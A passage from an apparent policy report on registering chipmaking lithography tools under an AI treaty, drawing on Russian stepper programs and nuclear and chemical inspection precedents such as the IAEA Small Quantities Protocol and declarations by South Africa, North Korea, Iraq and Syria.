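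The same limits would cover some machines that can make very little. Russia's planned EUV machine uses 11.2 nm light, so the common list would cover even the first version, with its tiny field and target of five wafers an hour. The list would also cover Substrate's X-ray machine. This part of the entry would not cover Lace's machine, because it prints with helium atoms rather than light or X-rays.

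Export controls can tolerate these gaps better than a registry can, because a government that discovers a gap can tighten the rule before the next sale, as the Netherlands did. Export rules do not cover a machine that its builder sells at home. If a treaty's first limit also left that machine out, inspectors might have no record of it by the time the parties tightened the limit.

### The argument for a capability line

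Leaving out machines that cannot print AI chips would save a lot of work, because most lithography machines now in use will never print part of one. Listing them all would mean asking makers of car sensors and power electronics to report to an AI treaty body. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale computing for similar reasons. Verifying smaller activities would require more intrusion and more precise methods, because small violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

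Secrecy is a stronger objection for Russia. Its fabs make chips for weapons, so a list of their machines and locations would help an enemy estimate Russian weapons production and choose targets. Scher and Thiergart see a similar difficulty with data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A rule that covered every medium or large data centre would include classified government networks, though most of the sites would have no AI chips. They prefer to track the chips. By the same logic, a state might accept a registry of machines that can print AI chips and reject one that included its missile suppliers.

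Registering these machines would also achieve little in the short run. Twenty 130 nm steppers would add about 0.02% to the world's AI computing power, and a treaty body with a few dozen inspectors would do better to send those inspectors to fabs with immersion scanners.

### The argument for listing every projection tool

A maker's early machines show how fast it is improving. Suppose a registry records the overlay of two Russian steppers built five years apart. If overlay fell from 50 nm to 40 nm, it would take about 30 more years to reach 10 nm at the same percentage rate of improvement. If it fell from 50 nm to 20 nm, it would take only about four. A registry that started with immersion machines would list neither stepper. Its first Russian deep-ultraviolet entry might come in 2034 at the earliest, and inspectors would have no earlier machines to compare it with.

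Another reason to list these machines is that they can be upgraded. A dry stepper can't become an immersion machine without a new lens, but a better wafer stage, sensors or control software could improve its overlay enough for multiple patterning. The machine would look much the same from outside, so inspectors could spot the change only if they had a record of its original parts and performance.

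The capability line may also have to move. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents could do in three years what takes 432 today. Their draft restricts AI research partly to slow this trend, but the restrictions might not stop it. If a treaty body later lowered the line, it would need a new baseline for machines that had been running unrecorded for years, some of which could have changed hands or disappeared by then.

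Deciding that a machine falls below the line also requires knowing its wavelength, aperture and overlay. If the state only has to report machines above the line, it makes that judgement alone.

### The Small Quantities Protocol

The IAEA faced this choice with states that have little or no nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept a safeguards agreement, which requires them to report their nuclear material and allow inspections. Applying the full agreement to a country with no reactor seemed wasteful. In 1974 the IAEA adopted a standard text for a Small Quantities Protocol, which is added to the agreement and suspends most of the agreement's detailed procedures. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor and kept what it had elsewhere below set limits, including one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes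 of natural uranium.

The suspended provisions included the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's rights to ad hoc and special inspections. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that this left the IAEA unable to verify that a state qualified. The IAEA concluded the protocol unless it had information that raised doubts. A state also had to give only six months' notice before bringing nuclear material into a new facility, so it could build most of a reactor before notifying the IAEA.

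The weakness became hard to ignore in 2005. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, reported on the protocol's limits in May, and the agency's board discussed his report in June. Three days after the meeting opened, Saudi Arabia signed a protocol. At the time, the IAEA was investigating the country as one of several possible customers of Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network, according to *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005). The suspicion wasn't proof, but the protocol would have made it harder for the IAEA to find out whether it was correct.

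On 20 September 2005 the board kept the protocol but changed its terms. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) lists three changes:

- A state with an existing or planned nuclear facility no longer qualifies.
- Every state must make an initial report on its nuclear material, and must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility.
- The IAEA can carry out inspections.

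States with small quantities still have less to do than others. They can, for example, combine several reports into one a year.

The old agreements took much longer to correct than the text, because each state had to accept the change. The IAEA counted 76 states with protocols in force at the time of the decision. In 2024 it drew safeguards conclusions for all but 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and it said those 15 all had protocols based on the original text. The IAEA reported that Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their protocols only between July 2024 and June 2025. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol at the end of 2024, after years of work on a research reactor in Riyadh.

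A registry that required no reports below a capability threshold would repeat the 1974 mistake. That exemption removed the report that could show whether a state deserved it. The light treatment itself was not at fault, and the board kept it. The 2005 terms suggest a better arrangement for lithography, in which every state files a short report and accepts visits, and any state that decides to build something more capable receives closer attention.

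Unlike small amounts of plutonium, which can add up to a bomb, 350 nm steppers can't add up to an immersion scanner, however many a state has. An unreported stepper is therefore less dangerous than unreported plutonium, which is a reason to keep its registry entry very short. The precedent's slow amendments are perhaps more worrying, because a registry that began with an exemption might need the consent of every exempt state to remove it.

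### A tiered rule

The rule sketched here would list every projection tool but require more detail for more capable ones. Each tier includes the fields of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Machines | Fields | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Light longer than 248 nm | Maker, serial number, year built, owner, site, wavelength, NA, status | Yearly update; occasional visits |
| Standard | 248 or 193 nm light without immersion | Measured overlay, throughput, field size, serial numbers of lens and laser, upgrades | Visit when the machine is accepted; notice of major upgrades |
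| Full | Immersion; light shorter than 193 nm; or overlay of 5 nm or better at 248 nm or below | Wafers exposed each month, machine logs, planned moves | Regular visits; notice before any move |

The full tier's overlay limit is meant to cover dry machines accurate enough for multiple patterning at 28 nm. Machines that print without light, such as Lace's, would belong in the full tier once they could expose one wafer an hour. That threshold would exclude the slow electron-beam writers in research laboratories.

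The STP-350 would get a brief entry. The 130 nm stepper and the planned 90 nm scanner would get standard ones, and Russia's first EUV machine would start in the full tier. ASML, Nikon and Canon could supply most of the brief entries for their own machines in bulk from their sales records, and the owner would only have to confirm each machine's site and status.

States that build their own tools would also have to report a new machine when they signed the contract to develop it, a duty modelled on the early design information in the revised protocol. For the 130 nm stepper, that would have been December 2021, almost five years before its acceptance tests, so inspectors would have known what to look for well before the machine was built.

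Registration would take little of a small maker's time. Suppose ZNTC builds five 130 nm steppers a year, an engineer spends two days on each machine's entry, and each machine's inspection occupies two employees for three days. That comes to 40 person-days a year. ZNTC will have to measure overlay and throughput for its customers anyway.

Disclosure would harm the program more. Competitors could learn from overlay figures how good its stages are, and Western governments could use details of the lens and laser to find foreign suppliers not yet under sanctions. The rule therefore requires the serial numbers of these parts but not the origin of their materials. The treaty body could keep individual entries confidential and publish only the number of machines in each tier, much as ASML and Nikon publish sales by light source. A small program would still lose some privacy, because a published total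 of one or two machines hides very little.

Registration would be lighter than the approval the MIRI draft requires for tools that make AI chips. ZNTC could deliver a stepper to a Russian factory without American and Chinese consent, as long as it reported the delivery afterwards. Russia might still refuse to register its tools unless it got something in return. Legal access to spare parts for its old ASML machines would be an obvious offer, but Western governments would have to relax their sanctions to make it.

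## What do first declarations under other treaties show?

The registry outlined in the previous section would start from each state's own list of its machines. South Africa, North Korea, Iraq and Syria each gave international inspectors a first account of their nuclear or chemical activities, and each left out something important. Inspectors had reasons to doubt each account within a year. They needed much longer to show that an account was complete, and came close only when the government opened its records.

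These cases also changed what inspectors look for. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked whether declarations were correct. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, former IAEA staff recall arguing in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, over whether a correct declaration was by definition complete. They decided that it wasn't, because a state can have everything it lists and also have things it left out.

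### South Africa: fifteen years of operating records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. It took them apart in 1990 and 1991, melted down the uranium and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 1991 it declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium to the IAEA without mentioning the bombs. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that South Africa had no duty to explain the material's origin or purpose. He was the IAEA's only weapons engineer and took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

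The IAEA calculated a balance for the enrichment plant to check whether any uranium was missing. Such a plant takes in natural uranium, about 0.7% of which is the isotope uranium-235, and separates it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder. The process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount going in should equal the amount coming out plus losses. If the product and the remainder contain too little, someone may have hidden the rest.

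The first attempt, reported in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), left an apparent discrepancy. The plant had measured its enriched uranium carefully but not its depleted uranium, which was worth little. That mattered because making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium leaves roughly 217 kg of depleted uranium, if that uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235. An error of 0.02 percentage points in that concentration would change the calculated uranium-235 total by about 43 grams, nearly 5% of the amount in the product.

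The team therefore reconstructed the plant's production from thousands of operating records, including its electricity use and its shutdowns. It could do this only because the plant happened to have kept 15 years of records, though the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated samples of the ink and paper, and their results agreed. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (September 1993) concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made.

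The list of facilities proved less reliable. In 1992 the team had found no evidence that it was incomplete. The team had also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, where it saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp but no evidence of nuclear testing. Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. It had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s to test them, but abandoned the site without testing a bomb, so the 1992 finding was accurate but limited. The list also left out the Circle, the complex where South Africa made most of its bombs. Workers had decontaminated it before the safeguards agreement took effect, so South Africa apparently didn't have to list it. A declaration of what a state has today can be complete and still omit most of its program's history.

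After the announcement, inspectors matched numbers on the surviving bomb parts to the log books for each weapon. They relied on what was left because South Africa had finished destroying most of the documents the day before de Klerk spoke. It had handwritten lists of the parts taken from the finished weapons, but none for the demonstration bomb or the experimental models. It also had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, because its engineers regarded both as ordinary metal.

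South Africa released the program's machine tools to other industries, and the IAEA kept checking on them until 2004. According to Kelley, the agency first formally concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2010, 19 years after the declaration.

### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea submitted its first report to the IAEA on 4 May 1992. It declared some plutonium and liquid waste, and said both came from a single campaign in 1990 to separate plutonium from a small reactor's used fuel. Inspectors sampled both.

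Plutonium's mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. Waste from the same campaign should fit the same history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), by July 1992 the plutonium didn't fit the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste didn't fit each other.

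The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. Evidence of the amount was probably at two sites where the IAEA suspected that North Korea stored nuclear waste. According to an account on a United Nations website, American satellite images revealed trees and other camouflage around the sites. Inspectors briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. They later received information that the building had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them return to take samples, arguing that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's information.

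In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded access. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, 11 months after the declaration. From then on, access depended on diplomacy. In 1994 North Korea allowed some measures it had first blocked, but told the IAEA this was a special exception prompted by its talks with the United States. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* shows that in 2002 the agency still couldn't verify the 1992 declaration, and the matter remains unsettled.

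The dispute had one lasting effect, which was on the evidence the IAEA could use. The board had previously objected to the agency using information that not every state could supply. PNNL's interviewee recalls that the agency could use such information routinely after the board considered it in early 1993.

### Iraq: tagging machines and tracking imports

Iraq is the closest precedent for a registry of machines. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. An IAEA team handled the nuclear work, and a new commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

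Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long. Kelley writes that it covered only activities the IAEA already knew about, and that inspectors found others within weeks. British, German and Dutch specialists had spent years tracking Iraq's purchases for its uranium centrifuges, so inspectors could look for manufacturing machines by serial number.

Destroying banned weapons wasn't enough, because Iraq could use ordinary industrial equipment to make more. UNSCOM therefore built an inventory of equipment that had both permitted and banned uses. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) explains how:

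- Iraq declared its equipment and activities, and had to update the declaration every six months.
- A team visited each site, tagged the relevant items and decided whether to install cameras or other sensors.
- UNSCOM then wrote a protocol for the site, recording what was there, how to monitor it and which other organisations it dealt with.
- Later inspections followed each item for as long as it existed.

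Iraq refused to take part until November 1993. Less than a year later, after visits by 27 teams, UNSCOM had written or was preparing protocols for about 155 sites and considered the system provisionally ready. UNSCOM never expected to finish the baseline, because Iraq's industry and the technology would keep changing.

From 1996 a second system covered imports. Both Iraq and the supplier reported each sale of listed equipment, and inspectors checked the item when it arrived and again after it was installed. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, calls such a mechanism critical to monitoring. Iraq welcomed it because it allowed legitimate purchases. Without the supplier's report, inspectors could easily have looked in the wrong place, because Iraq's weapons programs had bought goods through front companies and unrelated ministries. The United Nations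 found that these goods included machine tools for missile projects. In some places cameras were less useful than import records, since Iraq often avoided using a machine with a camera pointed at it.

The account of Iraq's past weapons went much worse. Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons and documents in 1991, which made a full accounting impossible. For four years it denied having a biological weapons program, and according to the Arms Control Association, UNSCOM found its eventual declarations too poor to serve as a baseline. After Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan in 1995, Iraq released many documents it had held back. UNSCOM then had to revise earlier favourable conclusions, which the United Nations said were generally based on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

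UNMOVIC judged in 2007 that most of what Iraq declared after 1995 had been accurate, but by then the finding made no difference. Inspectors had left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and the occupying powers' own search established that Iraq had no stockpiles. The war also damaged the equipment baseline. An UNMOVIC spokesman told RFE/RL (2004) that the destruction of sites was eroding the commission's data on thousands of tagged items.

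### Syria: a declaration amended again and again

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Although Syria was at war, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, confirmed that the declared amounts were correct and saw the last of the chemicals leave the country in June 2014.

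But Syria's declaration was incomplete. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to examine the gaps. The team's samples contained traces of nerve agents that Syria's account didn't explain, and Syria added activities and sites as the questions continued. By 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, so it had evidently kept some sarin or made more.

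The deadlock ended only when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW in and gave it access to documents and undeclared sites. In 2025 the organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the program, far more than Assad had declared. Israel had bombed some of them just after he fell and may have destroyed evidence.

### Did cooperation decide these cases?

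Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that politics mattered more than technique. Forden, who works at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks governments mainly ask whether a country has made a strategic decision to give up its program, and that inspectors can support that judgement but can't replace it. South Africa is his clearest example. The IAEA wrote that its findings were "consistent with" South Africa's account, which is well short of proof. The UN lifted its sanctions in October 1993, a month after the IAEA's report, but inspectors did not measure the last drum of uranium until 2011.

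The other cases largely support him. Inspectors' access in North Korea rose and fell with its relations with the United States, and Syria opened its undeclared sites to them after a change of government. UNMOVIC, which had stronger legal powers than any treaty body is likely to get, concluded that it still depended on Iraq's cooperation.

But cooperation didn't guarantee a full account. South African officials took the IAEA team everywhere it asked to go in 1992 but didn't tell it about the bombs. One team member says in PNNL's recording that the amount of uranium was far too large for reactor fuel, so the agency would have had to raise the matter eventually. Other states could also reject a cooperative state's account. Kelley says Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003, when its nuclear program no longer existed, and the invasion went ahead anyway.

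Inspectors' technical methods were most useful for proving declarations wrong. North Korea gave inspectors only limited access, but they needed just a few samples to contradict its declaration within about two months. No method could show that a declaration was complete without the state's help, and even then some gaps always remained. Forden proposes looking for a "technically coherent picture", a phrase from the IAEA's 1997 report on Iraq. Inspectors would search the whole program for inconsistencies and judge whether any that remained were significant. That seems a realistic standard for a lithography registry too. If Russia hid a stepper, inspectors might find a contradiction that exposed it, but they could not certify that Russia had hidden no others.

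### What carries over to lithography tools

The two most powerful techniques have no real equivalent for lithography tools. The more ordinary ones carry over much better.

| What inspectors relied on | Where | Equivalent for lithography tools |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | South Africa | Weak: counts of lenses and lasers limit the number of machines, but spares and rejects blur the result |
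| Isotopes or chemical traces | North Korea, Syria | None: a finished chip shows what some machine can print, but not how many machines exist |
| Build logs and part numbers | South Africa | Strong for series products, weaker for prototypes |
| Suppliers' records and import checks | Iraq | Strong for imported parts, weaker as a state learns to make its own |
| Tags and repeated visits | Iraq | Strong once inspectors have found the machine |

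Because the stakes are lower, inspectors also have some room for error. They could miss several 130 nm steppers without misjudging Russia's position in AI, but not several machines that can make 28 nm chips.

Size also helps. A working stepper needs a clean room, a steady temperature and a floor that hardly vibrates, which limits where it can run. A stepper in crates could be stored in almost any warehouse, but it couldn't print there, and its owner would have to realign it before using it again.

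Russia would also have less reason to lie than Iraq or Syria had, because owning a stepper would break no rule in the kind of registry sketched here, whereas each new item that Iraq or Syria listed could be evidence of a violation. Russia's main worries would be military secrecy and sanctions. South Africa had a similar worry about its suppliers, who had helped it evade sanctions, and the IAEA agreed not to investigate them. Kelley thinks this didn't prevent a satisfactory result. A treaty body could probably make the same concession to Russia, but it would lose some of the supplier evidence that was very useful in Iraq.

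Import checks would in any case be weaker than those on Iraq, where the Security Council could require every exporting country to report its sales. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russian fabs buy some of their parts through middlemen who have good reason not to report anything. Checks would work best for parts that few companies can make, such as the optical materials in Lassard's lasers.

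Inconsistent names can also make declarations hard to check. Inspectors in Iraq used building numbers that the United States had assigned, and Iraqi officials adopted them in their answers. When documents with Iraq's own numbers turned up, the officials refused to say how the two sets matched, and inspectors often couldn't work it out. Russian and Belarusian machines are identified by a mixture of model codes, project names and node labels, so a declaration that used only one of these would be hard to compare with contracts or factory records.

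The registry would also have to preserve its own files, because lithography tools can run for 30 years or more, longer than most inspectors' careers. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its day-to-day records of the South African inspections, and that staff shredded some of them after they reappeared in 2008.

Prototypes are likely to be the hardest part of a lithography baseline. Engineers rebuild them, reuse their parts in later ones and scrap the rest, and South Africa's missing records suggest that even a careful program may not write this down. It is already unclear whether Lassard has built two prototype lasers or as many as six. Kelley's first lesson from all his inspections is to destroy nothing before examining it thoroughly. The inspectors in Iraq broke this rule when they hurried to destroy centrifuge rotors and lost the evidence of how the designs had developed.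 If ZNTC scrapped its 130 nm prototype before anyone had examined it and noted its serial numbers, inspectors would later have no good way to tell whether it had been scrapped or hidden.

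## How can a baseline be set for a program that publishes little?

A treaty body could draw up a rough list of ZNTC's machines today from public records alone. The list would contain one 130 nm stepper, two electron-beam prototypes and at least one Progress STP-350, with many of the technical fields left blank. To turn it into a baseline, the body would need a declaration from Russia and visits to a few sites. Even then, it should record a range for the number of machines of each kind, because inspectors can't prove that a list is complete.

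The work has six steps:

1. List the organisations that build, buy, fund or host the machines.
2. Collect the public traces of each machine, with dates.
3. Ask the state for a declaration.
4. Compare the declaration with the traces.
5. Visit the sites.
6. Record what remains unknown, with a confidence level.

Inspectors should finish the second step before they start the third, and keep their file private. Iraq's first nuclear declaration in 1991 covered only what the IAEA already knew about, and Russia could do the same if it had seen the inspectors' file. If the file stays private, a declared machine that the inspectors had missed is a good sign, because Russia could have left it out. Inspectors should ask about any machine that is in the file but missing from the declaration, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as that engineers have already taken the prototype apart.

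### Finding the organisations

A known contract is the easiest place to start. For the 130 nm stepper, the industry ministry pays, ZNTC leads the work with Planar, Lassard supplies the lasers, and NM-Tech is the planned installation site. The STP-350 adds two buyers, Mapper and Industry Solutions. Each of these organisations has its own suppliers and hauliers.

Names are a poor way to keep track of these companies. Lursoft's *Dioničko društvo ‚Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center’*, a copy of the European Union's sanctions entry for ZNTC, lists nine versions of the company's name but only one tax number and one registration number. Planar's engineers sign their papers as employees of KBTEM-OMO, as Плебанович and Воронин did in 2017. Owners also change. According to CNews, a Dutch company founded Mapper in 2012, and Mapper has belonged since April 2022 to Astron, part of Rostec's Shvabe group.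 Inspectors would do better to file records under registration numbers and treat names and owners as details that can change.

The bidding for a contract can show who else might be building machines. The trade site russianelectronics.ru reported that the ministry had set aside 5.7 billion roubles for equipment for the 130 to 65 nm generations, and that ZNTC got the work because nobody else wanted it. ZNTC signed for 5.55 billion, so the larger figure was probably the ceiling price. The lack of other bidders suggests that no other Russian company was ready to build such a machine in 2021, which makes a second civilian program less likely. It is not evidence for or against a project that the defence ministry might have ordered in secret.

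Sanctions lists sometimes include a company that inspectors hadn't considered. Interfax's *EU sanctions Belarusian vacuum equipment producer Izovak* (2026) quotes the EU's reasons for listing Izovac, which put its deliveries to Russian defence contractors at about $200 million. Izovac makes vacuum equipment and ion-beam devices, which optics makers use to coat and finish lenses. No public evidence connects it with ZNTC's steppers, so it belongs on the inspectors' list only as a company to ask about.

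### What procurement records show

The best public evidence about ZNTC comes from people who were trying to do something else, such as recover money or hire a lorry.

The contract card, the page for the 130 nm contract in Russia's state procurement records, gives the price, the stages, the end date and the two wavelengths, 193 and 248 nm. These terms describe what the ministry ordered, which may differ from what ZNTC has built. The August acceptance document, as CNews reports it, lists two 193 nm lasers and no 248 nm source. ZNTC may have dropped the 248 nm wavelength, bought a foreign laser for it or left it for the final stage, and only ZNTC or the ministry can confirm which.

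The ministry's penalty claim, which it published in the card, gave the places where engineers were to set up the laser and the stepper. The claim is unusually good evidence because neither side had a reason to invent it, since the ministry had to admit that its project was late and ZNTC had to pay. But it describes a plan, and the laser may have moved since. CNews also found an October amendment under which ZNTC must return 124 million roubles of its advance for the fourth stage. The repayment and the acceptance of the stage should produce more documents that outsiders can follow.

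Even a signed document can make a program look more self-sufficient than it is. According to the acceptance document, the stepper uses domestic materials, but Lassard still imports some of the optical materials for its lasers.

The transport tender that led CNews to ZNTC's electron-beam machines had to include the distance, because a haulier can't quote a price without it. Frontier India's *Russia Quietly Finishes Its First 150 nm Lithography Machine* reports that the two prototypes were to be tested for about four months and then travel some 2,000 km to an unnamed recipient. That rules out Minsk, which is only about 700 km from Moscow, but several cities in the Urals and western Siberia would fit.

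All these records exist because a state body or state-funded company used an open procedure. A secret defence order would leave none of them, and a sale between two companies may leave very little. The two STP-350 sales, for example, became public only through a trade-forum announcement and unnamed sources.

### Catalogues, papers and trade data

Russia's industry ministry keeps a catalogue of domestic industrial products, which state buyers use to choose equipment. Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Domestic 350-nm Chip Lithography Machine in Industrial Catalog* describes the entry for ZNTC's 350 nm machine. The entry includes a document number, RAVC.442174.002TU, which would help inspectors match later records to the same model. The article also gives an alignment error of about 90 nm, a figure missing from ZNTC's own announcements. That error is roughly a quarter of the width of the finest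 line the machine prints, which is accurate enough for 350 nm chips, but 130 nm chips need an error about half as large.

The same article shows why a catalogue alone can't establish much. It gives the wavelength as about 365 nm, although the machine's laser probably emits at 354.7 nm. The only evidence that the machine is Russian is ZNTC's own statement, and nobody independent has checked how much of the machine Russian companies make. A catalogue entry also describes a model, so it doesn't show how many machines ZNTC has built.

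Engineering papers contain the best technical detail. Almost everything public about the lenses, lasers and overlay of Planar's older steppers comes from its engineers' articles in one Russian trade journal. In 2016 Аваков and colleagues wrote that Planar was already producing mask-making tools for 350 nm chips and had finished developing a set for 90 nm. But papers seldom include the number of machines built, and a company can stop publishing. Patents help mainly by linking inventors to employers. They are weak evidence that a machine exists, because an inventor can patent a design that nobody builds.

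Trade data are most useful for tracing foreign parts and second-hand machines, such as the ASML spares and the American etcher that investigators traced. They are likely to miss the shipments that matter most here, such as any lenses sent from Minsk to Zelenograd. Russia and Belarus belong to the same customs union, so goods made in Belarus normally enter Russia without a customs declaration.

### A sample entry

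The entry below covers the 130 nm prototype as an outsider could describe it in early December 2026. "Documented" means the information comes from an official document, usually as reported by the press.

| Field | Entry | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead maker | ZNTC | Documented | State contract |
| Partner | Planar, Belarus | Stated by officials | Deputy prime minister named Belarus; press reports name Planar |
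| Number built | One | Inferred | Penalty claim refers to a single prototype |
| Serial number | – | Unknown | – |
| Owner | – | Unknown | Ministry is the customer, but may not own the prototype |
| Site of the stepper | ZNTC, Zelenograd | Documented | Planned site in the penalty claim |
| Site of the laser | NM-Tech, Zelenograd | Documented | Planned site in the penalty claim |
| Type | Stepper, wafers up to 200 mm | Documented | Acceptance document and penalty claim |
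| Wavelength | 193 nm, possibly also 248 nm | Documented | Acceptance document; contract |
| Resolution | 130 nm | Documented | Specification only, no published measurement |
| Numerical aperture | 0.59–0.89 | Inferred | Rayleigh formula with k1 from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Overlay | About 43 nm or better | Inferred | Needs of 130 nm chips |
| Throughput | – | Unknown | – |
| Field size | – | Unknown | – |
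| Lasers | Two prototypes | Documented | Acceptance document |
| Status | Prototype, third stage accepted 7 August 2026 | Documented | Acceptance document |
| Acceptance tests | Autumn 2026, to finish by the end of the year | Stated by officials | Industry minister |

An official's statement and a document can support each other only if they come from different sources. РИА Новости quoted the minister on the test schedule, but his ministry also signed the contract, so the contract's end date of 31 December adds little confirmation.

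A single visit could fill most of the gaps. The lens, the laser and the frame should carry serial numbers, and ZNTC's engineers know the aperture and field size. Overlay and throughput take longer because inspectors have to measure them. Inspectors could also run a test exposure, seal the machine and count key parts as further checks.

Inspectors can also use the marks to decide what to ask first. Knowing the aperture would be more useful than knowing the throughput, because it would narrow the estimate of the finest pattern the machine could eventually print, which now ranges from 65 to 97 nm. Throughput matters little for a single prototype.

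### Boasting and concealment

Inspectors usually worry that a state will hide machines. With Russia they also have to allow for officials who announce machines too early.

Public reports on the STP-350, for example, disagree about when it was ready. In May 2024 TrendForce relayed foreign reports that the 350 nm machine was complete and in testing. The catalogue article dates its production to 2024. ZNTC itself announced that it had finished the machine in March 2025, and www1.ru wrote in April 2026 that ZNTC had started selling it. Frontier India's article on the electron-beam machines said that commercial deliveries had begun. Yet CNews reported that the first buyer was still waiting in September 2026. An inspector who relied on the earliest statements would have recorded a production machine more than two years too soon.

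A complete machine was probably on a test floor in 2024, and "complete" became "in production" as the news spread, without anyone necessarily lying. The wording of headlines adds to the confusion. In August 2026, CNews ran a headline saying that Russia has created a multi-beam lithography technology about 3,000 times more productive, but the article's summary describes the machine in the future tense. Tom's Hardware traced the Institute of Applied Physics' promise of a 7 nm scanner by 2028 to a regional development website, where institutes have an incentive to be optimistic.

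China has the same problem. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that rumours of a domestic 5 nm capability circulated for years and proved false. China's widely publicised 7 nm chips were made with foreign machines.

But China has also kept real progress quiet. A July 2026 Reuters story, carried by Euronext, cited a source who said China had begun producing its own immersion machines. Outsiders had learned of its prototype EUV machine in a similar way seven months earlier. Such leaks can show that a machine exists without showing how well it works. The July story quotes JP Morgan Chase analysts, who pointed out that making a handful of immersion machines is different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers.

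ZNTC publicizes some of its work and conceals the rest. Its chief executive gives interviews about future products, but the company refuses to comment on buyers, and nobody will name the recipient of the electron-beam machines. The company wants credit in Russia but has to avoid the attention of sanctions officials abroad. A single correction for "Russian exaggeration" would therefore not work.

The standard of evidence should depend on the decision. Weak evidence, such as a rumour or a tender, should be enough to put a machine on the list of questions. Changing its status from "prototype" to "product" or "in use" should require a document that would have cost somebody money if it were false, such as an acceptance certificate, a final payment or a delivery record.

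A state can also hide future production by overstating how many machines it has. Suppose it owns ten steppers and declares twelve. It can then build two more in secret and, if inspectors find them, claim they were among the twelve. Inspectors can prevent this by seeing every declared machine at the start and refusing to list any that the state can't show them.

### Estimating the machines nobody has seen

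Comparing two incomplete lists of a country's tools can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose that one list contains 6 tools, another contains 5, and 4 tools are on both. The second list then includes 4 of the 6 tools on the first, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of all the tools in the country, the total is 5 divided by two-thirds, or 7.5.

estimated total = first list × second list / tools on both = 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5

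Biologists count fish this way, by marking and releasing a first catch and then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. In this example the two lists name 7 different tools (6 + 5 − 4), so the estimate suggests that inspectors have missed at most one.

That is reassuring only if the lists are independent, meaning that a tool on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists of lithography tools rarely meet that condition. A country might have 12 tools, six from open state contracts and six from secret orders. Suppose the first list, from procurement records, has five of the open tools and one secret one, and the second, from the press, has five of the open tools and no secret ones. Because both lists consist mostly of open tools, they would share about four, and the formula would again give 7.5, although the true number is 12.

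The public record on ZNTC has this weakness. CNews reads the procurement system, and other outlets repeat CNews. Dexter's article on the first STP-350 delivery names CNews as its source. Governments also copy one another's sanctions lists. OpenSanctions' *JSC Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center* shows the company on Japanese, American, European and French lists, but the French entry probably just applies the European one. The listings also give inspectors no information about machines. Two lists built from these sources would overlap almost completely, which would wrongly suggest that hardly anything was missing.

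The opposite bias is also possible. State contracts mostly cover new domestic machines and customs records mostly cover old foreign ones, so lists from the two sources would share very few tools, and the formula would greatly overestimate the total.

A useful second list would come from a source independent of the first. Fabs usually pair a lithography tool with a line that coats wafers with resist and develops them after exposure, so a list of those lines could work. While fabs still buy the lines abroad, the foreign makers' sales records would be fairly independent of Russian contracts. According to www1.ru, ZNTC has started developing its own line for deep ultraviolet machines. Once it makes both the tools and the lines, the two lists will no longer be independent.

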